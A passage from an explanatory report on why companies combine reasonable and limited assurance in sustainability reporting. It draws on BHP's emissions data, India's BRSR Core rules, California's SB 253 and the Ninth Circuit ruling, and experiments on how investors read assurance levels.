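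Part 3 has the same two levels as the accountants' standards. For reasonable assurance, the verifier designs the work to give a high but not absolute level of assurance about historical data. The verifier considers where a material misstatement could arise, plans the evidence-gathering around those risks, and tests the data and the company's controls over that data. If the evidence supports the company's statement, the verifier gives a positive opinion.

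This is close to what an accountant means by reasonable assurance, and Part 3 likewise leaves sample sizes to the verifier's judgement. The main practical difference is that Part 3 covers only greenhouse gas statements, so a verifier who checks waste or water needs another standard, such as ISAE 3000. This may be one reason WBCSD found that Apple's certificates used more than one standard.

### Why companies draw the line there

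EY does not explain in its assurance report why BHP's Scope 1 and 2 emissions got the higher level. The rest of BHP's report contains evidence for several possible reasons.

#### Meters and invoices

BHP records the fuel used at each site throughout the year from supplier invoices, meters and changes in stockpiles. It records electricity from invoices or meters. EY can inspect all these records and compare them with one another.

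BHP warns that its Scope 3 data rely on third parties, estimates and assumptions and "may not be accurate or complete". The largest category is the processing of products BHP has sold, at 367.2 of the 429.0 million tonnes. BHP calculates these emissions by multiplying its production by industry-average emission factors. The factor for steelmaking comes from a 2020 International Energy Agency report.

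If BHP's customers emitted 10 percent more than these averages, the Scope 3 figure would be 36.7 million tonnes too low, which is almost four times BHP's Scope 1 and 2 total. EY could check every production record and every multiplication without finding this error.

Reasonable assurance is possible despite such uncertainty, as the IAASB's model shows, and much of BHP's calculation is simple enough to check thoroughly. But readers might take reasonable assurance to mean that the figure is close to the customers' true emissions. Scope 3 could be kept at limited assurance to avoid that misunderstanding, although this is an inference.

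Some Scope 1 emissions are also estimated. Methane makes up 12 percent of BHP's Scope 1 and 2 emissions. BHP measures some of it directly at an underground coal mine, but estimates methane from open-cut mines using the gas content of the coal. It finalises the open-cut emission factors only after the end of the year, and when a final factor isn't ready, it uses earlier measurements and the current mine plan. A revised methane model contributed to higher reported emissions at one of its coal operations in 2026. The figure with reasonable assurance therefore includes some modelled emissions, and Scope 1 and Scope 3 differ only in how much they rely on estimates.

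#### Older controls and more settled criteria

BHP's operations fall under mandatory emissions reporting schemes in Australia, Chile and Canada. The Australian measurement rules that BHP uses date from 2008, so it has had many years to build systems for collecting the data. Emissions are also checked by outsiders more often than other sustainability topics. *The State of Play*, a survey by the International Federation of Accountants and its partners, found that greenhouse gas emissions were the most widely assured category in 2023. This experience has probably produced stronger controls, though that is an inference.

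BHP's Scope 3 methods are still changing. In 2026, it changed the boundary for two Scope 3 categories and corrected the previous year's figure for purchased goods and services, which had wrongly included 1.1 million tonnes from Samarco, a mining business that BHP part-owns but does not operate. EY's work on Scope 3 that year was for limited assurance.

The corrected error was about 0.3 percent of total Scope 3 emissions, so it was probably immaterial to the total, and the correction isn't strong evidence against limited assurance. An error of the same size would have been about 13 percent of that year's Scope 1 and 2 emissions. BHP therefore needs much more precise records for the smaller total, and it has them.

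Even well-established criteria change. In 2026, BHP began using a "residual mix factor" for its Australian electricity, which is the emission factor for the grid electricity left over after contracts have allocated the renewable part to particular customers. It is higher than the factors BHP used before. Applying it to the previous year lowered BHP's emissions cut since 2020 from 36 percent to 34 percent.

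#### Executive pay and finance

A company has more reason to pay for reasonable assurance when money depends on the figure. BHP's chief executive has an annual bonus plan with a target value of 240 percent of base salary, and climate and environment measures make up 10 percent of the plan, or 24 percent of base salary. One of the six measures was to keep Scope 1 and 2 emissions at or below 9.5 million tonnes.

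The board judged that BHP had narrowly missed the emissions measure. According to the pay report, emissions were less than 1 percent above the target, or about 1 percent above it after an adjustment for production. But the published total of 9.4 million tonnes is below 9.5 million. BHP does not explain the difference in that passage, and it may have measured emissions for the bonus on a different basis. If so, EY's opinion on the published total might not cover the figure that affected the bonus.

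The narrow margin also shows a limit of reasonable assurance. EY does not publish its materiality threshold. If it used the 5 percent threshold from the earlier electricity example, an error could be too small to affect EY's opinion but large enough to change the bonus outcome. A board that wanted to rely on assurance when deciding a bonus could ask for a tighter threshold.

Pay can't fully explain why some figures get reasonable assurance and others only limited assurance. The same bonus plan includes the rate of injuries that could have been fatal, which BHP calls high potential injuries. That rate and a measure of serious safety, environmental and community events together also carry a weight of 10 percent, yet BHP's safety figures receive only limited assurance.

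Lenders may be one reason for the higher assurance, because some loans have interest rates that depend on the borrower's emissions, and a lender could ask for reasonable assurance on those emissions. This is an inference, since neither BHP nor Apple gives this reason. Apple's green bonds are related evidence, because EY examines how Apple spent the proceeds, but that examination does not raise the level of assurance on Apple's emissions.

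#### Cost

Cost probably matters too, though this is also an inference. The practitioner in the electricity example did several times as much testing for reasonable assurance as for limited assurance. Extending that work to Scope 3 would mean examining records from suppliers, shipping companies and customers, who may have no duty to cooperate. A company with a limited budget can get reasonable assurance on Scopes 1 and 2 using mostly evidence it already holds.

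The extra cost may differ between Scope 3 categories. BHP's largest category depends mainly on its own production volumes and published averages, so checking the calculation might be fairly cheap. Its figure for purchased goods and services covers many suppliers and could take much more work to check. A company that chose levels by cost alone might therefore set different levels for different Scope 3 categories. BHP uses one level for all of Scope 3, which is easier to explain.

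Companies may extend reasonable assurance to more disclosures as they improve their records. WBCSD advises them to "build up to" reasonable assurance. On that view, companies would start with Scopes 1 and 2 and add the other disclosures later.

### How common the practice is

IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) reports that most companies that get assurance get only limited assurance. Of the companies that disclosed sustainability information for 2024, 75 percent obtained assurance on at least some of it, up from 73 percent the year before. These figures come from the sixth edition of the State of Play study, the largest recent survey, which covers about 1,400 companies in 22 jurisdictions, with 100 from each of the six largest economies and 50 from each of the other 16.

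Morrison's *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* summarises the same study and puts limited assurance at 83 percent of engagements. The other 17 percent may include engagements with only reasonable assurance, engagements with both levels and reports that state no level, so the share of engagements that combine the levels could be lower than 17 percent. It could also be higher, because the study might count some combined engagements as limited.

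The split appears to be rarer among the biggest American companies. Journal of Accountancy's *Standardization of sustainability reporting improves, but obstacles remain* reports that 95 of the 100 largest disclosed sustainability information for 2024, and that 88 percent of those, about 84 companies, obtained assurance. Morrison reports that 99 percent of the American assurance reports gave limited assurance, so few could have given reasonable assurance on anything.

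American companies also rely more on verifiers from outside the audit profession. Audit firms issued 32 percent of the American assurance reports for 2024, compared with 59 percent worldwide. American readers are therefore more likely to see certificates from engineering and certification firms, as Apple's readers do. The audit firms' share is growing quickly, from only 11 percent in 2019, according to Journal of Accountancy.

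WBCSD counts companies that disclose both levels and finds considerably more of them. They accounted for about 19 percent of the reports it reviewed in the Americas, 18 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 10 percent in Asia and the Pacific. Its sample may contain more companies with an unusually strong interest in sustainability reporting. The unit of counting could matter too. If a company published one certificate at each level, WBCSD could count it as a combination, while a survey of individual assurance reports would record one limited and one reasonable assurance report.

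These figures suggest that between one in ten and one in five of the companies WBCSD reviews use both levels of assurance, and the practice is less common among large companies in general. None of the surveys shows how many of the companies with both levels apply the higher one only to Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

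## Two laws that set the level metric by metric: India and California

Most companies that use both levels of assurance decide for themselves which figures get the higher one, but in India and California public authorities have decided. India's securities regulator chose a set of environmental and social indicators and required reasonable assurance on them, starting with the largest companies in 2023–24. California's legislature set a timetable that ends in 2030 with reasonable assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions and limited assurance on Scope 3. Since then, India's regulator has begun to accept another kind of check, and a federal appeals court has held that California's Scope 3 requirement is probably unconstitutional.

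### BRSR Core in India

India's stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has required the 1,000 largest listed companies by market value to publish a Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report (BRSR) since the financial year 2022–23 (Deloitte, 2023). In it, each company describes its performance against nine national principles of responsible business conduct (KPMG, 2023).

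BRSR Core is the part of this report that SEBI selected for outside checking. SEBI's *BRSR Core* (2023), a circular to all listed companies, groups the indicators under nine attributes, which are separate from the nine principles. The accounting firm Singhi & Co counts more than 40 indicators. The attributes are:

- greenhouse gas emissions (Scopes 1 and 2);
- water;
- energy;
- waste;
- employees' wellbeing and safety;
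- gender diversity, including the gross wages paid to women;
- inclusive development, including job creation in small towns;
- fairness to customers and suppliers;
- openness of business, such as how much the company trades with related parties.

The core excludes Scope 3 emissions. More than half of its attributes concern people or business conduct, which companies elsewhere tend to leave at limited assurance. BHP's safety and workforce figures, for example, have only limited assurance.

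SEBI also specifies the data and method for each indicator, so the circular sets criteria as well as a level of assurance. A company may adapt the method to its industry but must disclose the change.

Some of the indicators are ratios, such as emissions divided by revenue. SEBI adjusts the revenue for purchasing power to make Indian companies easier to compare with foreign ones. Suppose a dollar costs 80 rupees at the market rate, but 20 rupees buy in India what a dollar buys in the United States. A company with revenue of 80 billion rupees has revenue of $1 billion at the market rate and $4 billion after the adjustment. If it emits 400,000 tonnes, its emissions intensity is 400 tonnes per million dollars at the market rate and 100 after the adjustment. The practitioner therefore has to check the conversion factor as carefully as the emissions.

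### The level SEBI first required

At first, SEBI required reasonable assurance on the whole core. This applied to the top 150 listed companies for 2023–24, the top 250 for 2024–25, the top 500 for 2025–26 and the top 1,000 for 2026–27. In the first year, the other 850 companies had to publish the same indicators but did not have to get them checked. India's financial year normally ends on 31 March, so the last 500 companies will not have to publish checked figures until after March 2027.

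The circular also requires the company's board to ensure that the practitioner has the necessary expertise. It bars the practitioner and its associates from selling consulting or other non-assurance services to the company or its group.

SEBI set a lower assurance level for the same indicators when they described other businesses. The top 250 companies were to report BRSR Core indicators for their main suppliers and customers, covering 75 percent of purchases and sales by value. From 2025–26, they would get limited assurance on these figures or explain why they had not. A company's own water use would have had reasonable assurance and its suppliers' water use only limited assurance, so the level depended on who held the records.

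A BRSR for 2023–24 could combine the levels. For example, a manufacturer ranked 100th by market value would have to get reasonable assurance on the core and could choose to pay for limited assurance on one other figure.

| Indicator | In BRSR Core? | Level of assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Yes | Reasonable, because SEBI requires it |
| Women's share of gross wages | Yes | Reasonable, because SEBI requires it |
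| Share of wages paid in small towns | Yes | Reasonable, because SEBI requires it |
| Scope 3 emissions | No | Limited, by the company's choice |
| Share of staff trained in human rights | No | None |

Women's share of wages is fairly easy to check. If the manufacturer paid 2 billion rupees in wages and 300 million of that went to women, the share is 15 percent. The practitioner can compare the payroll with bank payments and with the wage cost in the audited accounts.

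The small-town figure takes more judgement because the company has to classify each workplace by the size of the town. If one plant on the edge of a city accounts for a tenth of the wage bill, putting it in the wrong category would move the result by 10 percentage points, even if every payroll record was correct. Counting the staff who attended human rights training would take less judgement, since the company could use attendance lists, but that figure is outside the core.

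Ease of measurement therefore can't fully explain what BRSR Core contains. SEBI says it added small-town jobs, women's wages and openness of business because they are relevant to India and other emerging markets. A regulator that sets assurance levels by law can require the higher level for a claim because the public needs to rely on it, and then write criteria that make the claim possible to check.

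### Assessment instead of assurance

SEBI relaxed the rules in its circular *Measures to facilitate ease of doing business* (28 March 2025). Companies may now choose "assessment" or "assurance" for BRSR Core. An assessment is a third-party check under standards that the Industry Standards Forum, a group of industry associations, develops in consultation with SEBI. TaxGuru (2025), an Indian tax and company law website, reproduces the circular in full.

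SEBI said it wanted the change to make business easier, reduce the cost and effort of checking, and open the work to every profession. Opening the work to every profession did not require a new category, since the international standard also allows practitioners who are not accountants. However, an engineering firm may find a purpose-built assessment standard easier to follow than a general assurance standard.

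SEBI kept the timetable but dropped the word "reasonable" from the main requirement. In 2023, companies had to "mandatorily undertake reasonable assurance" of the core, whereas the revised paragraph requires them to undertake "assessment or assurance". On a literal reading, a company could now comply with limited assurance, although SEBI did not announce that it was lowering the level.

SEBI also did not place assessment on the scale from limited to reasonable assurance. Whether an assessment involves less work depends on the forum's standards. Two companies of the same size could publish the same women's wage indicator for 2025–26, one with reasonable assurance and the other with an assessment. Each has to name its provider and the type of check it obtained, so a reader can see that the checks differ but can't tell from the labels whether the assessment involved less work.

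The rules on suppliers and customers changed more. SEBI's revised text postponed reporting on them to 2025–26 and made it voluntary, and it made checking those figures voluntary from 2026–27. Companies that do report may leave out partners accounting for less than 2 percent of their purchases or sales. SEBI said it wanted to give companies more time to build their measurement systems and to protect small businesses from the cost. The planned split between a company's own figures and its partners' figures thus lost its legal force before the first limited assurance was due.

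### California's timetable

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) covers only greenhouse gas emissions. The governor approved it on 7 October 2023, according to LegiScan's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (2023). The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which writes the detailed rules, applies it to American companies, listed or not, that do business in California and have total annual revenue above $1 billion. According to CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Reporting*, companies report all three scopes each year for the previous financial year.

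An amended bill text in LegiScan's *California 2023 SB253 Amended* (2023) requires limited assurance for Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. It also requires the company to submit the practitioner's complete report, which would let readers see the summary of work behind a limited assurance conclusion. The law firm Akin's August 2026 guide, *California SB 253*, gives limited assurance as the 2030 level for Scope 3.

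| Year of report | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Scope 3 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Report due; CARB did not enforce limited assurance | No report due |
| 2027 to 2029 | Limited assurance | Reports planned from 2027, but the court ruling stands in the way |
| 2030 onwards | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance, if the requirement survives |

Sources differ on the assurance required in 2027. Akin lists limited assurance for Scope 3 in both 2027 and 2030. BDO's *California Rulemakers Provide Updates on Senate Bills (SB) 253 & 261* and Ramboll (2026) mention limited assurance in 2027 only for Scopes 1 and 2. CARB had planned to start Scope 3 reporting with five of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's categories, so the first Scope 3 reports would have left out part of the value chain.

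CARB is still writing the rules for 2027, including which assurance standards practitioners may use. According to BDO, that work does not cover the assurance requirements for 2030. The statute sets the split between the two levels, but nobody has yet settled how the split will work in practice.

### The first reports and the court case

CARB moved the first deadline from 10 August to 10 November 2026. National Law Review's *California Defers Scope 1 and Scope 2 GHG Reporting Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency would not require limited assurance that year. Companies could submit an existing annual report, a report prepared for another programme, or CARB's optional template.

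A company that was not collecting Scope 1 and 2 data on 5 December 2024, when CARB published its enforcement policy, could instead send a letter explaining why it was not reporting. Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) explains that CARB invited companies to describe their methods and emission factors but did not require it. The public record for 2026 may therefore include both a figure with reasonable assurance and one that nobody outside the company has checked, with no description of the criteria for either.

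Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) puts the number of companies covered at about 2,500, including the big AI developers. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic had published no carbon report. According to Legal 500's *SB 253 Is Official* (2026), CARB's staff aimed to publish the outcome within 90 days of the deadline, by 8 February 2027. The published outcome should show how many companies reported emissions and how many sent only a letter.

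On 9 November, the day before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge to the law. Business groups had sued in 2024, arguing among other things that compulsory climate reporting violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. They also challenged SB 261, a second California law, which requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change.

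The judges treated Scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech, which gets less protection. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that these disclosures give investors relevant facts about a company's own operations. California therefore had to show that the rule served a substantial public interest and was suited to it. The court found that the state would probably succeed, and cited studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

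The court held that Scope 3 disclosures are not commercial speech because they concern the conduct of other businesses. It therefore applied a much stricter test, which requires the state to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the companies' reliance on third-party estimates weakened California's case. The court doubted that such figures would do much to inform investors.

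This is close to the distinction companies make when they choose assurance levels. But the court was deciding what a state may compel companies to publish, and it did not rule on how thoroughly a practitioner should check it. Less certain information gets a lower level of assurance under SB 253 as written, whereas under the ruling its uncertainty helps to keep it out of the compulsory report.

The court also held that all of SB 261 is probably unconstitutional, because it requires predictions and judgements about climate risk as well as facts. The ruling on both laws is preliminary, and the judges decided only which side was likely to win.

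As of 4 December 2026, according to Holland & Knight, neither side had sought a rehearing. The trial court still had to issue the order blocking Scope 3 reporting and decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. The act expressly provides that its other parts survive if a court strikes one down, which favours keeping the Scope 1 and 2 requirements, but the trial court could still block the whole law. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that one of the three appeal judges would have blocked all of it, reasoning that emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

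### An illustrative report for 2030

Suppose the Scope 3 requirement survives, and a company reports 0.4 million tonnes in Scope 1, 0.1 million in Scope 2 and 4.5 million in Scope 3. Reasonable assurance covers Scopes 1 and 2, which make up 0.5 million of the 5 million tonnes, or 10 percent. The other 90 percent has limited assurance.

A 10 percent error in the Scope 3 figure would be 0.45 million tonnes, or nine tenths of the company's combined Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which are covered at the higher level. A 10 percent error in the Scope 1 and 2 figure would be only 0.05 million tonnes.

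The general formula for this comparison is:

error relative to the higher-level figures = e × (1 − s) / s

Here *e* is the percentage error in Scope 3, and *s* is the share of the total assured at the higher level. If *e* and *s* are both 10 percent, the result is 90 percent. If *s* is instead about 2 percent, as at BHP, the result is more than 400 percent.

The company's total of 5 million tonnes can't have reasonable assurance if most of it has only limited assurance. If a practitioner set materiality for the total at 5 percent, the threshold would be 0.25 million tonnes. Reaching it would take an error of 50 percent in Scopes 1 and 2 combined, but less than 6 percent in Scope 3. So although the more thorough work on Scopes 1 and 2 gives readers a great deal of assurance about those figures, it adds rather little about the total.

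If the company had left out a large supplier, raising Scope 3 to reasonable assurance would probably reveal the omission. As with BHP's steelmaking estimates, though, the higher level of assurance would not show whether true emissions matched the industry average.

If the ruling led the company to leave Scope 3 out of its report, reasonable assurance would cover all 0.5 million tonnes reported. The share at the higher level would rise from 10 to 100 percent without any change in the work, although readers would have less information. A coverage percentage is therefore useful only if readers also know what the company left out.

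### Arguments for fixing the level by law

Supporters of the California law mostly defend compulsory disclosure rather than the law's split between assurance levels. After the ruling, Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies, restated its support for the state's climate laws. Mary Nichols, a former chair of CARB, told Marketplace that she hoped public data would pressure companies to reduce their emissions. The case for setting the levels by law is partly an inference from these aims and from the problems with voluntary splits.

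One argument for setting assurance levels by law is comparability, the reason SEBI gave for its purchasing-power ratios. If two steelmakers of similar size must both get reasonable assurance on their Scope 1 emissions under the same criteria, a reader can compare the numbers without first comparing the practitioners' reports. If each company chooses its own level, part of any difference between the numbers may come from how thoroughly the practitioners checked for errors.

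Setting the level metric by metric works only because the companies report the same items. SEBI has a list of indicators, and California can rely on the three scopes of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. A law that set assurance levels for claims in AI safety reports would need a similar list of claims that every developer makes, with criteria for each.

The law can also stop a company from choosing the assurance level that suits it for each metric, such as the higher level for falling emissions and the lower one for rising injuries. SEBI's original rule removed that choice for emissions and safety because both were in the core. The 2025 change restored some of the choice by letting companies choose the type of check.

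One drawback of setting assurance levels by law is that practitioners have less reason to question a poor division of metrics between those levels. ISSA 5000 normally lets them presume that a legally required engagement has a rational purpose.

### Arguments against

Business groups object to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce called the state's two climate laws "untenable mandates" (CalChamber, 2025). The groups that sued told the court that their members were already incurring compliance costs they could not recover, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* (2024). They objected to the reporting laws as a whole, so their complaint does not show how much of the cost came from assurance. It is better evidence of opposition to compulsory reporting than of a problem with having two assurance levels.

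SEBI's change of course is stronger evidence, because SEBI itself had required reasonable assurance and later cited cost as a reason to allow an alternative. Varghese (2023), in *Is SEBI's BRSR Core Utilitarian Or Distractive?*, doubted from the start that the core would fully achieve SEBI's aims of making disclosures more reliable and compliance cheaper. Those aims conflict to some extent, since more thorough checks cost more. Limiting those checks to a core set of indicators reduces the cost, but the company must still pay to check every indicator the regulator includes, including any that its investors ignore.

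A second objection is that the higher level of assurance can leave out the largest figure. Holland & Knight note that Scope 3 probably makes up the bulk of most companies' emissions. In the 2030 example, a reader who saw "reasonable assurance" might not realise that it applied to only a tenth of the emissions.

The effect also varies between industries. An electricity generator with the same total of 5 million tonnes might have 4.4 million in Scope 1, 0.1 million in Scope 2 and 0.5 million in Scope 3. The same law would give it reasonable assurance on 90 percent of its emissions. A legal split therefore makes the level of assurance on each metric comparable between companies, but not the overall reliability of their reports.

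A legislature could respond by setting the level according to a figure's size. Each company would then have to get reasonable assurance on its largest category, whichever scope that was in. But the categories would differ between companies, which would make their reports harder to compare. Some companies would also have to pay for thorough checks on data that their suppliers might refuse to share.

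The size of Scope 3 also somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a supplier's factory emissions are Scope 3 for the customer but Scope 1 for the supplier. If the same law covers the supplier, a practitioner will have given reasonable assurance on those emissions in the supplier's own report. That assurance does not establish what share of the emissions belongs to each customer. California's law also covers a supplier only if it is an American company that does business in the state and has more than $1 billion in revenue.

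## Experiments on whether readers notice the level

Using different assurance levels within one report helps readers only if they notice the difference and adjust their trust. To test this, researchers have shown people assurance reports with different levels and compared their reactions. The experiments address whether readers can tell the levels apart, whether the level changes what they believe or do, and whether explanatory wording helps. Most give each person a report with a single level, so they provide limited evidence about engagements that combine levels.

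### Telling the levels apart

Practitioners used to call the two levels "high" and "moderate". Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003), in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, found four kinds of moderate assurance report in use around the world:

- an opinion on procedures;
- negative assurance, the "nothing has come to our attention" form that limited assurance uses today;
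- positive assurance;
- positive assurance with a paragraph on its limitations.

They compared how much assurance Australian shareholders took from a high assurance report and from each of the four moderate ones. Sheldon (2016) summarises the results in a doctoral dissertation, *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*. The shareholders could distinguish high from moderate assurance with three of the four wordings. Negative assurance was one of the three, with a p-value below 0.05, which means a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the wording had no effect.

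Sheldon's own experiment was less encouraging. He recruited American adults online who had bought shares in the past year, and showed them the greenhouse gas pages of an invented drinks company. They then read an accountant's report that gave reasonable assurance, limited assurance or both, and rated how much verification the accountant had provided, from 0 to 6. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of report (p = 0.168).

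Many readers also missed what kind of checking the accountant had done. In Sheldon's first pilot, only 23 of 66 people correctly answered a question about the assurance described in the report. After he adjusted some of the questions and added three that tested comprehension, 21 of 29 people passed in a second pilot. All of these people were given the accountant's report, whereas a reader of BHP's annual report has to find it.

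*The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* reports an experiment in which participants thought that a limited assurance report conveyed more assurance than a reasonable one, when the reverse is true. They may have been relying on the everyday meaning of the words. "Reasonable" can mean "fairly good", and a newcomer can't tell from the word that it is the higher of the two levels.

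### Trust and investment decisions

Readers who know which assurance level is higher may still trust reports at either level equally. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, varied whether a sustainability report had assurance, at which level, and whether an accountant or a specialist consultant provided it. Their participants were non-professional investors in Australia, according to *The impact of corporate social responsibility assurance on investor decisions*, a later paper on Chinese investors. Assurance made the environmental and social information seem more reliable, but the level made no significant difference overall.

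The assurance level mattered only in combination with the provider. Sheldon reports that readers found a report with reasonable assurance more credible when the assurance came from an accounting firm rather than a consultant. With limited assurance, the provider made no difference. A company like Apple, which uses several kinds of verifier, could therefore get different reactions to certificates at the same level.

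Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect in *Managing Expectations*. They gave 117 MBA students, standing in for private investors, a report by an invented electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water. The report included a graph showing that the company had beaten its water target. An auditor's report gave either reasonable or limited assurance. The students rated, on scales from 1 to 11, how sure they were that the water information was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The researchers put the same questions to 110 auditors from large accounting firms, who averaged nearly nine years of experience.

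| Average confidence (1 to 11) | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |

The students trusted the water information less when it had limited assurance, but the difference was only about half as large as it was for the auditors. The two groups were almost equally confident in the information when it had reasonable assurance, but the students were significantly more confident than the auditors when it had limited assurance. If the auditors are right about how much confidence limited assurance deserves, private investors trust it too much. Bhaskar and colleagues note that the auditors' answers show what auditors believe and don't establish how much confidence is correct.

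The evidence that the two groups reacted differently to the assurance level is weaker than the evidence that each group reacted to it. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.042 in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which looks in both directions, would give about 0.08. For about half the students, the company reported on six topics chosen for investors, and for the rest it reported on 28 chosen for a wider audience. The set of topics made no significant difference to the students' confidence or to how the assurance level affected it.

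A more important limitation is that every participant had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before giving a rating. Those who got one wrong received feedback and tried again. The experiment therefore measured how people adjust their trust once they know the level. The effect on someone skimming a real report is probably smaller.

A low level of assurance can also do a company more harm than having none. Rivière-Giordano, Giordano-Spring and Cho (2018), in *Does the level of assurance statement on environmental disclosure affect investor assessment?*, tested 108 financial analysts in a French setting where assurance was voluntary. Environmental disclosure made the analysts more likely to recommend a company, but they were less likely to recommend one whose disclosure had low-level assurance than one with no assurance statement.

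This seems odd, since some checking should be better than none. The analysts may have treated the low level as a signal, reasoning that a company with good records would have paid for the higher one. Bhaskar's students may have reasoned similarly, since they rated management as slightly more credible when it had chosen reasonable assurance (p = 0.060), though the auditors did not. If the analysts were reacting to the company's choice, the penalty should shrink where a law sets the level, as in California, because the company no longer chooses it. This is an inference, since both experiments concern voluntary assurance.

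### Whether explanatory wording helps

Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, tested "contrasting statements", which tell readers how limited and reasonable assurance engagements differ in the amount of evidence and the resulting assurance. Each participant read a report at one level, with or without such a statement. Low and Boo also measured how much each participant already knew about assurance.

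| Reports with a contrasting statement | Less informed readers | More informed readers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Could not tell the levels apart | Could not tell the levels apart |
| Limited assurance only | Could not tell the levels apart | Could tell them apart |
| Both | Could tell them apart | Could tell them apart |

The middle row shows the rule at the time, which worked only for better-informed readers, who needed the least help. A less informed reader of a limited assurance report may take "substantially less" as boilerplate. A reader of a reasonable assurance report without the statement doesn't learn that a lower level exists, so has no reason to give the report extra credit.

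ISSA 5000 still requires the warning only for limited assurance, but every combined report includes some limited assurance and so must carry the warning. Anyone who reads it learns that there are two levels and which is lower. Low and Boo's evidence suggests that this could make a combined report easier to interpret than a report with reasonable assurance alone. But the longer list of limited assurance procedures could still look like more work.

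Sheldon found a weaker effect of wording in a follow-up with 80 people. Each person read either the conclusion of an accountant's report or the conclusion and the paragraph describing the scope of the work, written at one of the two assurance levels. The extracts made no detectable difference to how reliable readers thought the emissions figures were (p = 0.826). Readers who saw both paragraphs of the reasonable assurance report perceived slightly more verification than those who saw both paragraphs of the limited assurance report (p = 0.075). With about 20 people per extract, the test could have missed anything but a large effect.

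### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Readers | What they judged | Limited compared with reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Australian shareholders | Assurance conveyed | Different in three of four wordings |
| Hodge and colleagues | Australian private investors | Reliability of the report | No overall difference |
| Sheldon | American private investors | Credibility of emissions figures | No difference |
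| *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* | People making investment judgements | Assurance conveyed; the investment | Higher |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | MBA students | Confidence in one disclosure | Lower |

The sharpest conflict is between the results of Sheldon and Bhaskar's team. Both experiments used American report wording, and both limited assurance reports stated that a review is "substantially less in scope" than an examination, the American term for reasonable assurance work. The wording therefore can't explain much of the difference in results.

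The attention checks probably explain more of it. Bhaskar's students had to identify the level before they could continue. Sheldon asked whether the accountant had provided the same verification on all four emissions figures, and excluded people who answered wrongly. Someone with a limited assurance report could correctly answer "yes" without knowing whether that verification was the higher or the lower level. In the main experiment he kept 259 of 734 participants after this and other exclusions, but even they may not have known which level they had seen.

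Sample size is a less convincing explanation. Bhaskar's two groups of students differed by about half a standard deviation (the typical distance of individual ratings from their average). Sheldon divided 259 readers among four versions of the accountant's report, or about 65 per version. A comparison of two groups that size has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. His comparisons within a single performance group had only about 22 readers per version and could easily have missed such a difference.

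The effect of the assurance level may also depend on the company's performance. Sheldon varied whether the company's emissions were much better than the industry average, about equal to it or much worse. He also asked readers how reliable the report was as a whole. They found it more reliable with limited than with reasonable assurance when emissions were much better than average (p = 0.030), but more reliable with reasonable assurance when emissions were much worse (p = 0.058).

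Sheldon suggests that the contrasting statement alerted readers to a higher level of assurance that management had not bought. This could explain why readers of the limited assurance report trusted the dirty company less, but not why they trusted the clean company more. Good news doesn't generally lead readers to favour limited assurance either, since the students in Bhaskar's experiment still preferred reasonable assurance even though the company had beaten its target.

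Private investors seem able to take the assurance level into account when something forces them to notice it, but otherwise they seem to react to it weakly or unpredictably.

### Two levels inside one report

Sheldon also tested a combined engagement, which he calls "hybrid" assurance. The company reported four figures: its Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions and its percentage cut in emissions. In the hybrid reports, the accountant gave reasonable assurance on two figures and limited assurance on the other two. Sheldon varied which pair got the higher level and which level came first in the report.

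The hybrid reports made the emissions disclosures neither more nor less credible than reports with one level did. He had expected readers to trust a company with good results less when they saw the two levels side by side, because they would wonder why management had not bought the higher one for everything.

The order of the levels may have affected how reliable the clean company's report seemed. Readers trusted it more when limited assurance followed reasonable assurance than when reasonable assurance stood alone (p = 0.052). They trusted it less when reasonable assurance followed limited assurance than when limited assurance stood alone (p = 0.097). Sheldon interprets this to mean that the second level carries more weight. The evidence for this is thin, because he made 19 such comparisons and about two would have p-values below 0.1 by chance. Seven did, but many of the comparisons reuse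 the same groups of readers.

The larger problem is that Sheldon asked about the disclosures as a whole. Suppose one reader would give the two more thoroughly checked figures 5 out of 6 and the other two 3, while another would ignore the difference in checking and give all four figures 4. Both might rate the disclosures as a whole at 4. The result therefore doesn't show whether readers used the levels as intended or ignored them.

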